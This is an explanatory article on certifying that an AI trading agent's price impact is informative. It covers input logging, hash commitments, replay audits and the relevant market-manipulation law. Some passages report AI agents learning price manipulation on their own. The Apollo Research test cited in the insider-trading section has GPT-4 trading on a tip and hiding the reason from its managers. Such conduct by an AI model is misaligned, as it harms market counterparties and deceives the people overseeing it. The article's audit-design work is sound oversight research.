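# Auditing an AI trading agent's information inputs to certify that its price impact is informative

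## How a trade moves a price, and when that counts as manipulation

Auditing an AI trading agent's information inputs is a proposed way to check why the agent moves prices. An AI trading agent is a program that chooses its own trades in a financial market. Like any sizeable trader, it pushes a price up when it buys and down when it sells. Sometimes the agent has information about what the asset is worth, and its trades bring that information into the price. In other cases the agent, or the firm that runs it, profits from the price movement itself, for instance because the firm also owns a contract whose payout depends on the price. The order records can look identical in both cases. Under the proposal, an auditor logs everything that reached the agent before each order, works out which inputs produced the order, and certifies that the agent's effect on prices reflects information.

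The proposal relies on a 1980s economic theory of why trades move prices. It also touches on what counts as manipulation, which lawyers and economists still dispute.

### Orders, positions and price impact

An order is an instruction to buy or sell some quantity of an asset. A market order trades at the best price available at that moment. A limit order sets a price and stays open until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. Once an order trades, it changes the trader's position, which is the amount of the asset the trader holds. A trader can also have a linked position, which is a holding whose value depends on the asset's price, such as an option (a right to buy or sell at a fixed price), a swap (an agreement to exchange payments that depend on the price) or a contract that settles in cash against an index.

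Price impact is the change in an asset's price that someone's orders cause. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) gives the standard explanation. Professional liquidity suppliers, today typically high-frequency trading firms, stand ready to buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the offer). They don't know who they are trading with. A trader with better information buys only when the share is worth more than the offer, so the supplier loses on those trades and has to earn the money back from everyone else through the gap between bid and offer. Because a buy order may come from someone with good news but never from someone acting on bad news, each purchase raises the supplier's estimate of what the share is worth. Each sale lowers it for the opposite reason.

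Prices respond to orders because some orders carry information and the liquidity supplier cannot tell which. An uninformed order therefore moves the price as far as an informed order of the same size.

### What an AI trading agent is

An AI trading agent follows a rule it has learned, whereas older trading programs follow rules that a person wrote. The agent's rule takes inputs (recent prices, news, its own holdings, and anything else that reaches it) and returns orders.

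Some agents learn the rule by reinforcement learning. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes how such an agent starts with random actions and learns, by trial and error, a policy that maps each state of its surroundings to the action that earns the most reward. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the approach in trading to Moody and Saffell in 2001. The designer shapes the agent's behavior mainly through the choice of reward. In that paper's simulations, traders chase trends or trade too much because doing so earns them reward.

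Other agents are large language models with a written task and access to tools, such as a news feed and a way to place orders. Tran and Yu (2026) tested a minimal version of such an agent in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. In each period, the model read a plain-language description of the market, an instruction to maximise total profit, the last 30 periods of trading and a note it had written to itself. It replied with an order and a new note. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as theory predicts for competing traders. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did not account for how much trading the market could absorb.

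Tran and Yu also trained a still smaller model by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and it settled on an order size equal to the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. This rule was not apparent from the model's profits, which in one version of the market were about 1.15 times the competitive level, as much as a cartel would have made. An outsider has to find a learned agent's rule by experiment, because nobody wrote it and a crude rule can produce good results.

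### Kyle's model

Analyses of informed trading usually start from the model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). The simplest version of the model has one round of trading and three kinds of participant.

Only the informed trader knows the asset's value, v, in advance. Everyone else knows only that v is normally distributed around today's price p₀ with standard deviation σᵥ. The informed trader orders x shares. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value, order a random net amount u, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. A market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price equal to its best estimate of v given that total. Competition among market makers keeps their expected profit at zero.

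Kyle shows that exactly one pair of linear rules is consistent, in the sense that each rule is the best response to the other:

- the informed trader's order: x = β(v − p₀), with β = σᵤ/σᵥ
- the market maker's price: p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

The coefficient λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. Its inverse, 1/λ, measures market depth, the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar. Impact is large when the informed trader is likely to know a lot (high σᵥ) and small when plenty of noise trading hides the informed trader's orders (high σᵤ).

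The order rule maximizes the informed trader's expected profit. Noise traders' orders cancel out on average, so an informed trader who buys x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx per share and earn a total profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives v − p₀ − 2λx = 0, so x = (v − p₀)/(2λ).

If a share trades at $100.00, with σᵥ = $1 and σᵤ = 50,000 shares, then λ is 1/100,000 of a dollar per share, or 1 cent per 1,000 shares, and β is 50,000 shares per dollar. The signal, s, is the difference between what the trader knows the share to be worth and its current price. If the trader learns that the share is worth $100.40, then s is 40 cents, the best order is 50,000 × 0.40 = 20,000 shares, and the price rises on average by 20 cents, to $100.20. The trader expects to make 20 cents on each of 20,000 shares, or $4,000. An order for 10,000 shares would have an expected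 profit of $3,000, because the margin is wider but the quantity is smaller. An order for 30,000 would also have an expected profit of $3,000, and an order for 40,000 would raise the price by 40 cents on average, leaving no expected profit.

With these figures, the informed trader and the noise traders contribute equally to the variation in total orders. A market maker who sees net buying of 20,000 shares therefore attributes half of it, 10,000 shares, to the informed trader. An informed order of that size corresponds to a signal of 20 cents, so the market maker raises the price by 20 cents.

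The informed trader thus stops halfway, and half of the private information gets into the price in a single round. When Kyle extends the model to continuous trading, all of the information is in the price by the end. A single price is still a poor guide to what the informed trader did, because noise trading alone moves this share's price with a standard deviation of 50 cents.

Kyle's model assumes that the trader's information is correct, but the mechanism works without that assumption. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), a review of research on price impact, points out that the price moves towards whatever the informed trader believes, right or wrong. Price impact is informative when it moves the price towards the asset's value because the order was based on information about that value. A trader who is confident in a worthless signal has just as much impact,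 but none of it is informative.

### What a linked position does to the best order

Now give the same trader a linked position that gains or loses as much as L shares would, valued at the price at which the share trades. The market maker does not know about it and goes on using the same λ. The trader's expected gain now has two parts, the profit on the shares and the rise in the linked position:

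(s − λx)x + Lλx

Setting the derivative to zero gives s − 2λx + λL = 0, so the best order is

x = s/(2λ) + L/2

The term s/(2λ) is the information-only order, the best order for a trader with the same information and no linked position. The term L/2 is price pressure, meaning buying intended to move the price because the move benefits a position that the trader or its owner holds. It does not depend on the signal or on λ, so the trader adds half of the linked position to its order whether the market is deep or shallow, though this moves the price more in a shallow market.

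With a signal of 40 cents and L = 60,000, the order becomes 20,000 + 30,000 = 50,000 shares. The average price goes to $100.50, 10 cents more than the share is worth. The trader knowingly overpays for every share, but the gain on the linked position exceeds the loss.

| Signal | Linked position | Best order | Average price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$0.40 | none | buy 20,000 | $100.20 | $100.40 |
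| +$0.40 | 60,000 shares | buy 50,000 | $100.50 | $100.40 |
| −$0.40 | none | sell 20,000 | $99.80 | $99.60 |
| −$0.40 | 60,000 shares | buy 10,000 | $100.10 | $99.60 |
| +$1.00 | none | buy 50,000 | $100.50 | $101.00 |

In the table, when the signal is +40 cents, the price under pressure ends up 10 cents from value, while the honest order leaves it 20 cents away. The linked position made the price more accurate in this trade, but only by luck. With a signal of −40 cents, the trader buys a share it knows to be overpriced, and the price finishes 50 cents too high instead of 20. Averaged over all the signals the trader might receive, and counting the noise, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the price rises from 71 cents to 77 cents. Whether a price landed near the asset's value on a given day is therefore weak evidence of why the trader bought.

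### Which trades count as manipulation

Fox and colleagues use "open-market manipulation" to mean manipulation through real trades on an open market, without false statements. They divide it into two types.

Naked open-market manipulation involves trading only the shares. The trader buys, which pushes the price up, then sells when selling pushes it down by less. In the three authors' example, a manipulator buys 10,000 shares over ten days, and each 1,000 shares raise the quotes by 10 cents. Selling lowers them by only 5 cents per 1,000 shares, so the manipulator clears $2,000 without knowing anything about the company. The asymmetry has to be predictable, and they think it seldom is. It can arise just before an earnings announcement, when liquidity suppliers are most afraid of insiders and react most strongly to any order imbalance. It can also arise when there are few limit orders on one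 side of the market, or when many traders have placed orders to buy automatically if the price passes some level.

In a market like the example above, where impact is permanent, proportional to the size of the order and the same at all times, a trader has no asymmetry to exploit. A trader who buys 10,000 shares at $100.10 a share and then sells them at $100.00 loses $1,000 on average. Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, prove more generally that when permanent impact does not vary over time, it must be linear in the size of the trade. Otherwise, some sequence of purchases and sales that ends with no shares makes money on average. With the linear impact of the example, pressure is profitable only if the trader also has a linked position.

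Where price impact is not linear, a learning agent can discover profitable manipulation on its own. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes an agent trained in a simulated market where permanent impact grows far less than proportionally with order size. The agent had to begin and end with no shares, and it had no formula for price impact, only its reward. At intermediate volatility it learned profitable manipulation and did better than a conventional method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate the parameters from data. The conventional method did better at low volatility, and neither found a profitable manipulation at high volatility. Because the simulated market was built to allow manipulation, the experiment doesn't measure how often real markets allow it. It does show that an agent can learn to manipulate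 prices when nobody has asked for it or mentioned it in the agent's instructions.

The other type is open-market manipulation with an external interest, where the trader has a stake in the price apart from what they can buy and sell the shares for. The linked position in the example is such a stake. Fox and colleagues illustrate this type with *United States v. Mulheren*. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held some 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western, and the company's chairman had said it would buy Boesky's block only at the market price, then $44.75. Boesky told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if the stock traded at 45. The next morning Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares, the price reached $45, and within minutes Boesky and Icahn sold to the company for about $1.68 million more than they would have received at the earlier price. Mulheren's purchases lost $64,406. A jury convicted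 him, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 1991 because it found the evidence of his purpose too weak.

No asymmetry is necessary here. The gain on the outside interest only has to exceed the cost of the trading, and it easily does when the interest is sizable. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies traders who hold a contract on an asset's price and trade the asset just before the contract settles. It traces the mechanism to a 1992 model by Kumar and Seppi.

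Economists have looked for a definition based on harm. The best known comes from *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2008). It proposes that a trading strategy should not count as illegal price manipulation unless the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices less accurate as signals for allocating resources and makes markets less liquid, so that people find it harder to transfer risk. Requiring both harms protects ordinary activity. Informed trading reduces liquidity but makes prices more accurate, and a company hedging its risks may distort prices but gives others someone to trade with.

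The test fits the 50,000-share order badly because that order makes the price less accurate on average but does nothing to drive market makers away. On average, the market maker loses $4,000 to the trader on the information-only order but gains $5,000 on the larger one, because the trader overpays. Fox and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same conclusion, which is that manipulation with an external interest gives a liquidity supplier extra business, much like one more uninformed trade.

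Even the loss of accuracy depends on market makers not expecting the linked positions. Suppose they do expect them, and the positions are unrelated to value and equally likely to be on either side. In Kyle's model, market makers then treat the additional orders as more noise, so λ falls, informed traders trade more, and the price ends up exactly as accurate as before. As some experimental support, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* cites laboratory markets in which other traders anticipated and discounted manipulators' biased orders, which left accuracy intact.

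Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) seem to accept that their definition leaves cases out. In slides for a talk at Columbia University, they classify quoting fake prices to influence a cash-settled contract as illegal but not as manipulation, if it does not affect later trading opportunities. They also defend some heavy buying as such contracts expire, since the trader may only be replacing exposure that is about to disappear. Fox and colleagues object that a test requiring both harms permits any strategy that does a little good in one respect and much damage in the other. They argue that the external-interest type does its damage through contracts. Hundreds of trillions of dollars of agreements refer to market prices, and if one party can move the price, the other has to spend money watching for it or stop using market prices.

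This looks like the better account of what is wrong with the 50,000-share order, because whoever is on the other side of the linked position pays for the move. It also means that a certificate of informative impact would have to establish that the information accounts for the order, which is a narrower claim than the absence of market-wide harm.

The rival definitions agree on how hard manipulation is to establish from outside. In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, Ledgerwood and Carpenter, two economists at the Brattle Group consultancy, quote Kyle and Viswanathan's observation that a legal and an illegal scheme may involve identical behaviour, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator". In the last row of the table, for example, a trader with no linked position and a signal of $1.00 also buys exactly 50,000 shares and also moves the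 price to $100.50. A signal of that size is one standard deviation, which is not unusual for this share, so anyone accused of buying 30,000 shares too many can reply that the news looked better than it turned out to be. Ledgerwood and Carpenter argue more generally that a trader can rationalise almost any seemingly uneconomic trade given a different set of information, so proof of intent usually needs emails, recordings or a witness.

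Fox and colleagues are more hopeful about cases where a trader with an external interest buys just before the price determines that interest's payoff. They would impose sanctions based on the timing alone, because hardly anyone would buy then for another reason. Their rule works for a contract with a known settlement time, once an investigator knows that the trader holds it, but it is little use against a linked position that its owner values continuously. For naked manipulation ahead of an earnings announcement, they concede that no observable conduct distinguishes the manipulator from an investor who did the research and turned out to be right.

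For a human trader, the inquiry usually ends there, because nobody can recover exactly what the trader knew at a given moment. An AI agent receives its information as data, and the firm that runs it can keep a copy. If the copy shows a signal of 40 cents, the information-only order was 20,000 shares, and the firm can no longer explain the other 30,000 by claiming that the agent had better news.

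## Stating what the certificate would claim

An auditor with a full copy of an agent's inputs could certify several different things. Four claims matter here, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Completeness: the input log, which is the time-stamped record of everything that reached the agent before each order, has nothing missing.
2. Dependence: the order depended on the signals in the log, so different signals would have produced a different order.
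3. Information: those signals carried information about the asset's value.
4. No pressure: the agent placed no part of the order for its effect on a linked position.

Completeness, dependence and information can all hold for an agent that is manipulating the price.

### Three true claims and a manipulative order

Suppose the trader in the running example, with its 40-cent signal and a linked position of 60,000 shares, is an AI agent. It buys 50,000 shares, 30,000 of them to raise the value of that position.

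Even a perfect log of what reached the agent doesn't show what the agent did with it. If the agent can see its owner's positions, the log records a motive to manipulate the price, but not whether the agent acted on it.

The auditor can test whether an order depended on the signal by replay, running the recorded agent again on altered inputs. With the signal set to zero, the agent buys 30,000 shares instead of 50,000, so its order did depend on the signal. An honest agent's order would also fall by 20,000 shares, from 20,000 to zero. The test gives the same result for both agents because the linked position adds 30,000 shares to the first agent's order whatever the signal is.

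Accurate information doesn't help either. When a true signal of −40 cents implies that the shares are overpriced, the agent with the linked position still buys 10,000 of them. Its order does depend on the bad news, because the agent would otherwise buy 30,000.

The no-pressure claim needs careful wording because an order can depend on a position for an innocent reason. Suppose a bank has sold a client a swap that exposes the bank to rises in the share price as if it were short 60,000 shares. The bank buys 60,000 shares to cancel that exposure. It places the order entirely because of its position, but any rise in the share price caused by the purchase increases what it owes on the swap. An agent that wanted to profit from price pressure would sell instead.

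The direction of the trade doesn't always separate the two. A currency dealer who has agreed to sell pounds to a client at the 3 p.m. benchmark rate may buy pounds beforehand, a practice called prehedging. This protects the dealer if the pound rises, but it can also push up the rate the client pays. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, note that the line between legitimate prehedging and illegitimate front-running, or trading ahead of a client's order, is hard to define. An auditor who reconstructed every purchase could still have to decide whether the purchases were legitimate.

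### Informed or not, manipulative or not

Whether a trader has information and whether the trader is manipulating the price are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | With a 40-cent signal and no linked position, an agent buys 20,000 shares | With a 40-cent signal and a linked position of 60,000 shares, an agent buys 50,000 |
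| Uninformed | A pension fund sells 20,000 shares to pay its pensioners, or a bank buys shares to hedge a swap | With no signal and a linked position of 60,000 shares, an agent buys 30,000 |

The pension fund's sale lowers the price as much as an informed sale would. It isn't informative, but it is lawful and legitimate. If an auditor cannot establish that a trade's price impact is informative, it follows only that the claim is unproven. Treating a refused certificate as a finding of manipulation would penalize everyone who trades to hedge or to raise cash.

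Agents can also learn to manipulate prices without information. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments in a simulated stock market where an agent traded shares while holding a contract that paid according to their volume-weighted average price. The agent's only goal was profit. Under two reinforcement learning methods, it learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average, and it gained more on the contract than it lost on the shares. The other traders in the market did better as a result, so they had no reason to report the manipulation. The losers were outside parties whose contracts used the same average.

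### The order, the episode or the policy

The auditor also has to decide what the certificate covers.

A single order is the easiest thing to audit, since it has one time stamp, one set of inputs and one quantity. But some manipulation is visible only across several orders. In spoofing, for example, a trader places a bid or offer intending to cancel it before it trades, and the order looks ordinary until the trader cancels it. A trader who buys to push the price up and then sells at a profit also needs at least two orders. US securities law reflects this in Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which, as Fox and colleagues quote it, prohibits certain kinds of "a series of transactions".

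A trading episode would include every order, change and cancellation from when the agent starts to build or reduce a position until it has finished, along with the settlement of any linked position. This is closer to what a regulator would investigate. But someone has to choose where the episode begins and ends, and a firm could end it just before a linked contract settles, so the auditor would need to fix the boundaries in advance.

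The certificate could cover a policy version, which is a fixed copy of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools. This would suit anyone deciding whether to let the agent trade, because they care about its future orders. The auditor can also test a fixed copy on many signals and positions, not just those that occurred. But the certificate lapses when the agent changes, and it may be unclear when that has happened. For example, the notes that Tran and Yu's language-model agents wrote to themselves could change the agents' behavior without a new version.

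In 2011 a trade group, the Petroleum Marketers Association of America, asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps, to set standards for firms to log and give notice of significant changes to their trading algorithms, including changes to how the algorithms interpreted news. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) records the request and declines it as beyond the scope of the rules it was adopting.

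The episode seems the best unit for a claim about conduct, provided the certificate also names the policy version that did the trading. Tests of that version can then support the claim, but they can't replace examining what the agent did.

### European law

European law defines manipulation mainly by its effects. The definition in Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) covers any transaction, order or other behavior that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at "an abnormal or artificial level". This part of the definition doesn't mention intent.

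There is an exception if the trader establishes that the trade had legitimate reasons and conformed with an accepted market practice. A practice counts as accepted only if a national regulator has recognized it under Article 13, after considering matters such as its transparency and its effect on liquidity. Recognition in one market doesn't carry over to another unless the regulator there also accepts the practice.

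A certificate would be evidence that the agent traded for legitimate reasons. It might also help at an earlier stage, since a purchase prompted by real good news arguably sends the market a true signal. It could not establish that the trading followed an accepted practice, because only a regulator can recognize one. It would also do little for an agent that sent misleading signals by flooding a market with orders, making it hard for other traders to pick out the genuine ones. Article 12 specifically includes such algorithmic trading, however good the agent's information.

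### American law

US law puts more weight on intent, but the requirements vary. Under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which covers fraud and manipulation through fraud, recklessness is enough, and nobody has to prove an artificial price. The CFTC defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Rule 180.2 covers manipulation without fraud and is harder to satisfy. The regulator has to prove that:

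- the accused was able to influence prices
- the accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand
- the price was in fact artificial
- the accused caused it

Under Rule 180.2, the no-pressure claim would be evidence about intent, and the information claim would be evidence about whether the price was artificial. One claim can be true when the other is false, as in the running example, where the 50,000-share order happened to leave the price closer to value than the honest order did. A defense lawyer could argue that the larger order made the price less artificial. A prosecutor could reply that a price is artificial if illegitimate demand produced it, however close it is to value, and that 30,000 shares of the demand came from the linked position.

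Mills and Dildei, in *The Necessity of Price Artificiality in Manipulation and Attempted Manipulation Claims*, argue from the defense side that wanting to move the price is never enough to support a manipulation claim. In their view, even attempted manipulation requires a "dangerous probability" of an artificial price. If they are right, some agents that fail an audit for price pressure will not have broken any manipulation rule.

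The CFTC has also declined to adopt a definition close to the no-pressure claim. In 2011, economists at the Brattle Group proposed defining manipulation as anomalous trading intended to move a price in order to profit on other transactions that depend on it. The CFTC preferred to consider all the facts of each case, so a no-pressure certificate would address one important fact without settling the legal question.

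The fit with securities law is even looser. Section 9(a)(2) applies when the purpose of the trades is to induce others to buy or sell, and an agent trying to raise the value of a swap may not be trying to get anyone else to trade. Section 10(b) prohibits "manipulative" devices but doesn't define the word, and Fox and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree about whether trading alone can violate it. A court that requires a false statement may never consider the reasons for the agent's order.

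### Intent when no person chose the strategy

If an agent learned its strategy by itself, it is unclear whose intent a court should examine. Lawyers writing in 2025 and 2026 largely agree that this is a gap. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that Rules 180.1 and 180.2 presuppose a person capable of forming the required state of mind. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI, but did not explain how to apply the intent requirements to an autonomous system. Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, similarly notes that courts developed scienter, the culpable state of mind that securities fraud requires, with human defendants in mind.

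Suing or prosecuting the firm doesn't remove the difficulty. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. One desk may run the agent while another holds the linked position, so no single employee knows enough to have that intent. US courts disagree about whether they can combine what several employees knew, and in 2011 the CFTC declined to rule that out.

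Recklessness looks like the more practical route, and an audit could count for or against the firm. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) recommends that firms document what the users of a trading tool intended and regularly audit the tool's behavior. A firm that did so could show that it took care. But if an audit found 30,000 shares that the agent's information could not explain, and the firm left the agent running, the firm would struggle to claim that it didn't know.

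Some proposals would make audits more important by basing liability on what the firm did to prevent harm rather than on what someone intended. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would make anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as essentially a negligence standard. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that blanket liability for conduct nobody could foresee would discourage useful innovation. She would vary the standard with the system's purpose, autonomy and degree of human supervision, and add periodic audits.

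### Information that is unlawful to use

All four claims can be true of an illegal trade. Suppose the 40-cent signal comes from a leaked merger plan, and the agent has no linked position. It buys 20,000 shares and the price moves towards value. The impact is informative, but the trade may be insider trading. The audit would help the prosecution, because it would show that the order depended on the leak.

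*Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) discusses a test of this situation by the safety organization Apollo Research. The researchers had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio under pressure to perform. A simulated employee gave it a tip, such as news of a coming merger, and warned that trading on it was not allowed. In some runs, the model traded anyway and hid the reason from its managers. Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system's misaligned behavior had led to insider trading.

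Whether a trade is lawful depends on where the information came from and which market the agent used it in. Under US securities law, an insider may not trade on the company's important nonpublic information, and an outsider may not do so in breach of a duty to the source. Commodity rules are more permissive. Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to disclose nonpublic information, so a grain company that knows its own harvest is poor does not have to announce this before trading.

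Inside information can also enter an agent through its training data. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, a firm might be liable for trades by a model trained on such information even if no employee ever saw it, though the Securities and Exchange Commission has not yet brought a case on that theory. Proof would be difficult because models don't record which training data influenced an output. They can also retain patterns from information that is now stale, or infer from permitted data something equivalent to an insider's knowledge. An input log that starts when the agent begins trading would omit the training data, so anyone certifying that the inputs are complete has to specify whether that includes the training data.

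## Logging everything that reaches the agent

To check whether an input log is complete, an auditor needs a list of the channels through which information can reach the agent. Information about positions matters most, and it can arrive through almost any of these channels.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on historical Chinese share prices. Each prompt listed the agent's holdings, cash and return so far, and the outcomes of its previous orders. One of the agent's six tools returned the portfolio, and another checked draft orders against trading limits. The prompts in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) also included a 52-step memory of orders that the risk system had cut back or blocked. An agent whose purchases are repeatedly cut back can infer that it is close to a limit, even if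 it isn't shown its position.

| Channel | What to record | How it can carry position information |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | Every quote and trade, as received | The firm's own orders and trades appear in it |
| News and documents | Full text and version | A regulatory filing can disclose the firm's large holdings |
| Derived features | The values and the code that calculated them | A feature such as "shares still to buy" depends on the position |
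| Inventory | The holdings shown to the agent | Directly, and the total may include linked positions |
| Profit and loss | Every figure shown to the agent | How much it changes when the price moves gives the size of the position |
| Margin and risk-limit messages | Every message and the limit behind it | A demand for collateral after a price fall implies a position that gains when the price rises |
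| Human instructions | Standing instructions, chat messages and settings | "Try to finish above $100.50 today" implies that someone gains from a high price |
| Stored memory | Contents before and after each run | An old note can preserve a position that the agent no longer sees |
| Tool results | Each request, response and error | A portfolio or risk-check tool can return holdings |
| Messages from other agents | Full text and sender | A hedging agent that asks for shares reveals what it is hedging |
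| Model version | Weights, software and settings | Training on the firm's past trades can build in a habit that suits its usual position |
| Random seed | The seed of every run, including discarded runs | The firm can try many seeds and keep the order that suits its position |

Profit and loss is easy to overlook. In the running example, the linked position equals 60,000 shares, so each 1-cent rise in the share price adds $600 to the firm's profit. An agent that sees the profit figure and the share price can work out the position's size from a few observations.

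The log also has to include runs that didn't lead to a sent order. Otherwise a firm could run the agent ten times, send the largest order and log only that run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends giving each attempt its own identifier, so that a retry cannot hide the attempt before it.

### Recording what the agent knew at the time

The log should hold point-in-time data, meaning the figures available when the agent acted, without later corrections. Suppose a company reports earnings of $2.00 a share at 9:00 and corrects the figure to $1.80 at 11:00. An agent that bought at 9:05 acted on the $2.00 figure. If the auditor replays the agent using a database that holds only the corrected figure, the agent may sell, and the auditor may wrongly suspect a hidden input.

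Each item therefore needs two dates, one for the period or event it describes and one for when it reached the agent. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which covers language models in financial firms, proposes "bi-temporal" audit trails of this kind. Zhu and colleagues enforced a similar rule in their simulations by limiting the market-data tools to data from the previous trading day or earlier.

Arrival times can matter to a fraction of a second. If a news agency publishes a story at 10:00:00.000 and it reaches the agent 300 milliseconds later, an order sent at 10:00:00.200 cannot have been based on it. The firm should timestamp each input when the agent reads it, using the same clock that times the agent's orders. EU rules already require high-frequency traders to keep the clocks that time their orders within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time.

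### Committing to the log

A firm under investigation has a reason to edit its log. In the running example, changing the signal from 40 cents to $1.00 would make the 50,000-share order look legitimate.

A cryptographic hash prevents this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an early entry changes every later hash. The firm sends the latest hash to the auditor or a regulator regularly, perhaps every minute. It can keep the log itself secret until someone needs to inspect it. If the firm later changes the 40 cents to $1.00, the log's hashes will no longer match the ones it sent.

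A hash doesn't show that the log was accurate when it was written. For example, Khatchadourian's records listed the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as zero for Anthropic's models, but the program had never sent that setting. The program also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs, and left the lists of tool outputs in those logs empty. Both records would still have matched their hashes. Routing all inputs through a separate gateway that writes the log is safer, because the agent's software then doesn't have to report what it received.

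The log also has to be organized so that an auditor can use it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test on 44 records of language-model agents developing trading strategies. When the records included intermediate files, organized by stage and linked to each other, an auditing model found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 runs could be replayed. When the same files were unorganized, the model found 43% of the evidence, and no run could be replayed. With only the final files, it found 28%, and again no run could be replayed.

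### Replaying the agent to find missing inputs

To test whether the log is complete, the auditor loads the recorded version of the agent, feeds it the logged inputs in their original sequence and compares the resulting orders with those the agent sent. Suppose the agent in the running example bought 50,000 shares, and its log contains the 40-cent signal but no record of a position. The replay produces an order for 20,000 shares. Either the log is missing something that accounts for the other 30,000, or the model's output varies enough at random to explain the difference.

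The replay has to run without any outside connection. If the agent's software can still reach the firm's position database, the input missing from the log will reach the agent again, and the replayed orders will match the originals even though the log is incomplete.

Tools complicate replay. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new results, from a controlled replay, in which it gets the recorded ones. Only the controlled replay tests the log. But the replayed agent may make a tool call that the original agent didn't, and the log will have no result for it. The auditor could count this as a mismatch, or supply a result from a point-in-time database and note that the replay has departed from the original.

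A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a missing input goes unnoticed if it did not affect the orders tested. This could happen if, for example, the firm had no linked position that week. The auditor should therefore choose periods when the firm held large linked positions, in both directions.

### Making language models repeat themselves

An auditor who has the inputs and the seed can usually reproduce a small trading model's order, but often can't reproduce a language model's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers. The temperature was zero, so the model should always have chosen the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave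 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. An agent's buy and sell orders can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

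Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. It also reports that a single request that needs reproducibility can slow down the others in its batch, which cut total output by 56% in one test. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing any part that fails.

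Reproducible computation has since become faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports calculations that are unaffected by batching, with minimal loss of speed, for both training and use. *BlockLock* (2026) gets identical outputs from standard software by fixing the size and layout of the batch. An auditor can therefore expect a firm that runs its own model to reproduce its orders exactly, provided the firm keeps the same hardware and software.

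### How much difference to tolerate

A firm that rents a model from an outside provider usually can't control the batch or the hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the outputs anyway. The checker runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen. Because the checker follows the recorded text, one difference doesn't throw off everything after it. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The checker sets the threshold for suspicion using known honest runs on all the types of hardware it considers acceptable. The method needs a copy of the model, so it works for openly available models, but for proprietary ones only if the provider cooperates.

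General-purpose tolerances are too loose for checking a replayed trading order. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) would accept a replay if 98% of characters match for code, or 10% for prose. Even a 98% match is not enough for an order, because the one token that differs could be the quantity. The orders "buy 20,000" and "buy 50,000" differ by only one character. *LLM Output Drift* uses a tolerance of 5% for financial workflows. This would let the agent add 1,000 shares to every 20,000-share order without failing, and create the same price pressure as a linked position of 2,000 shares would.

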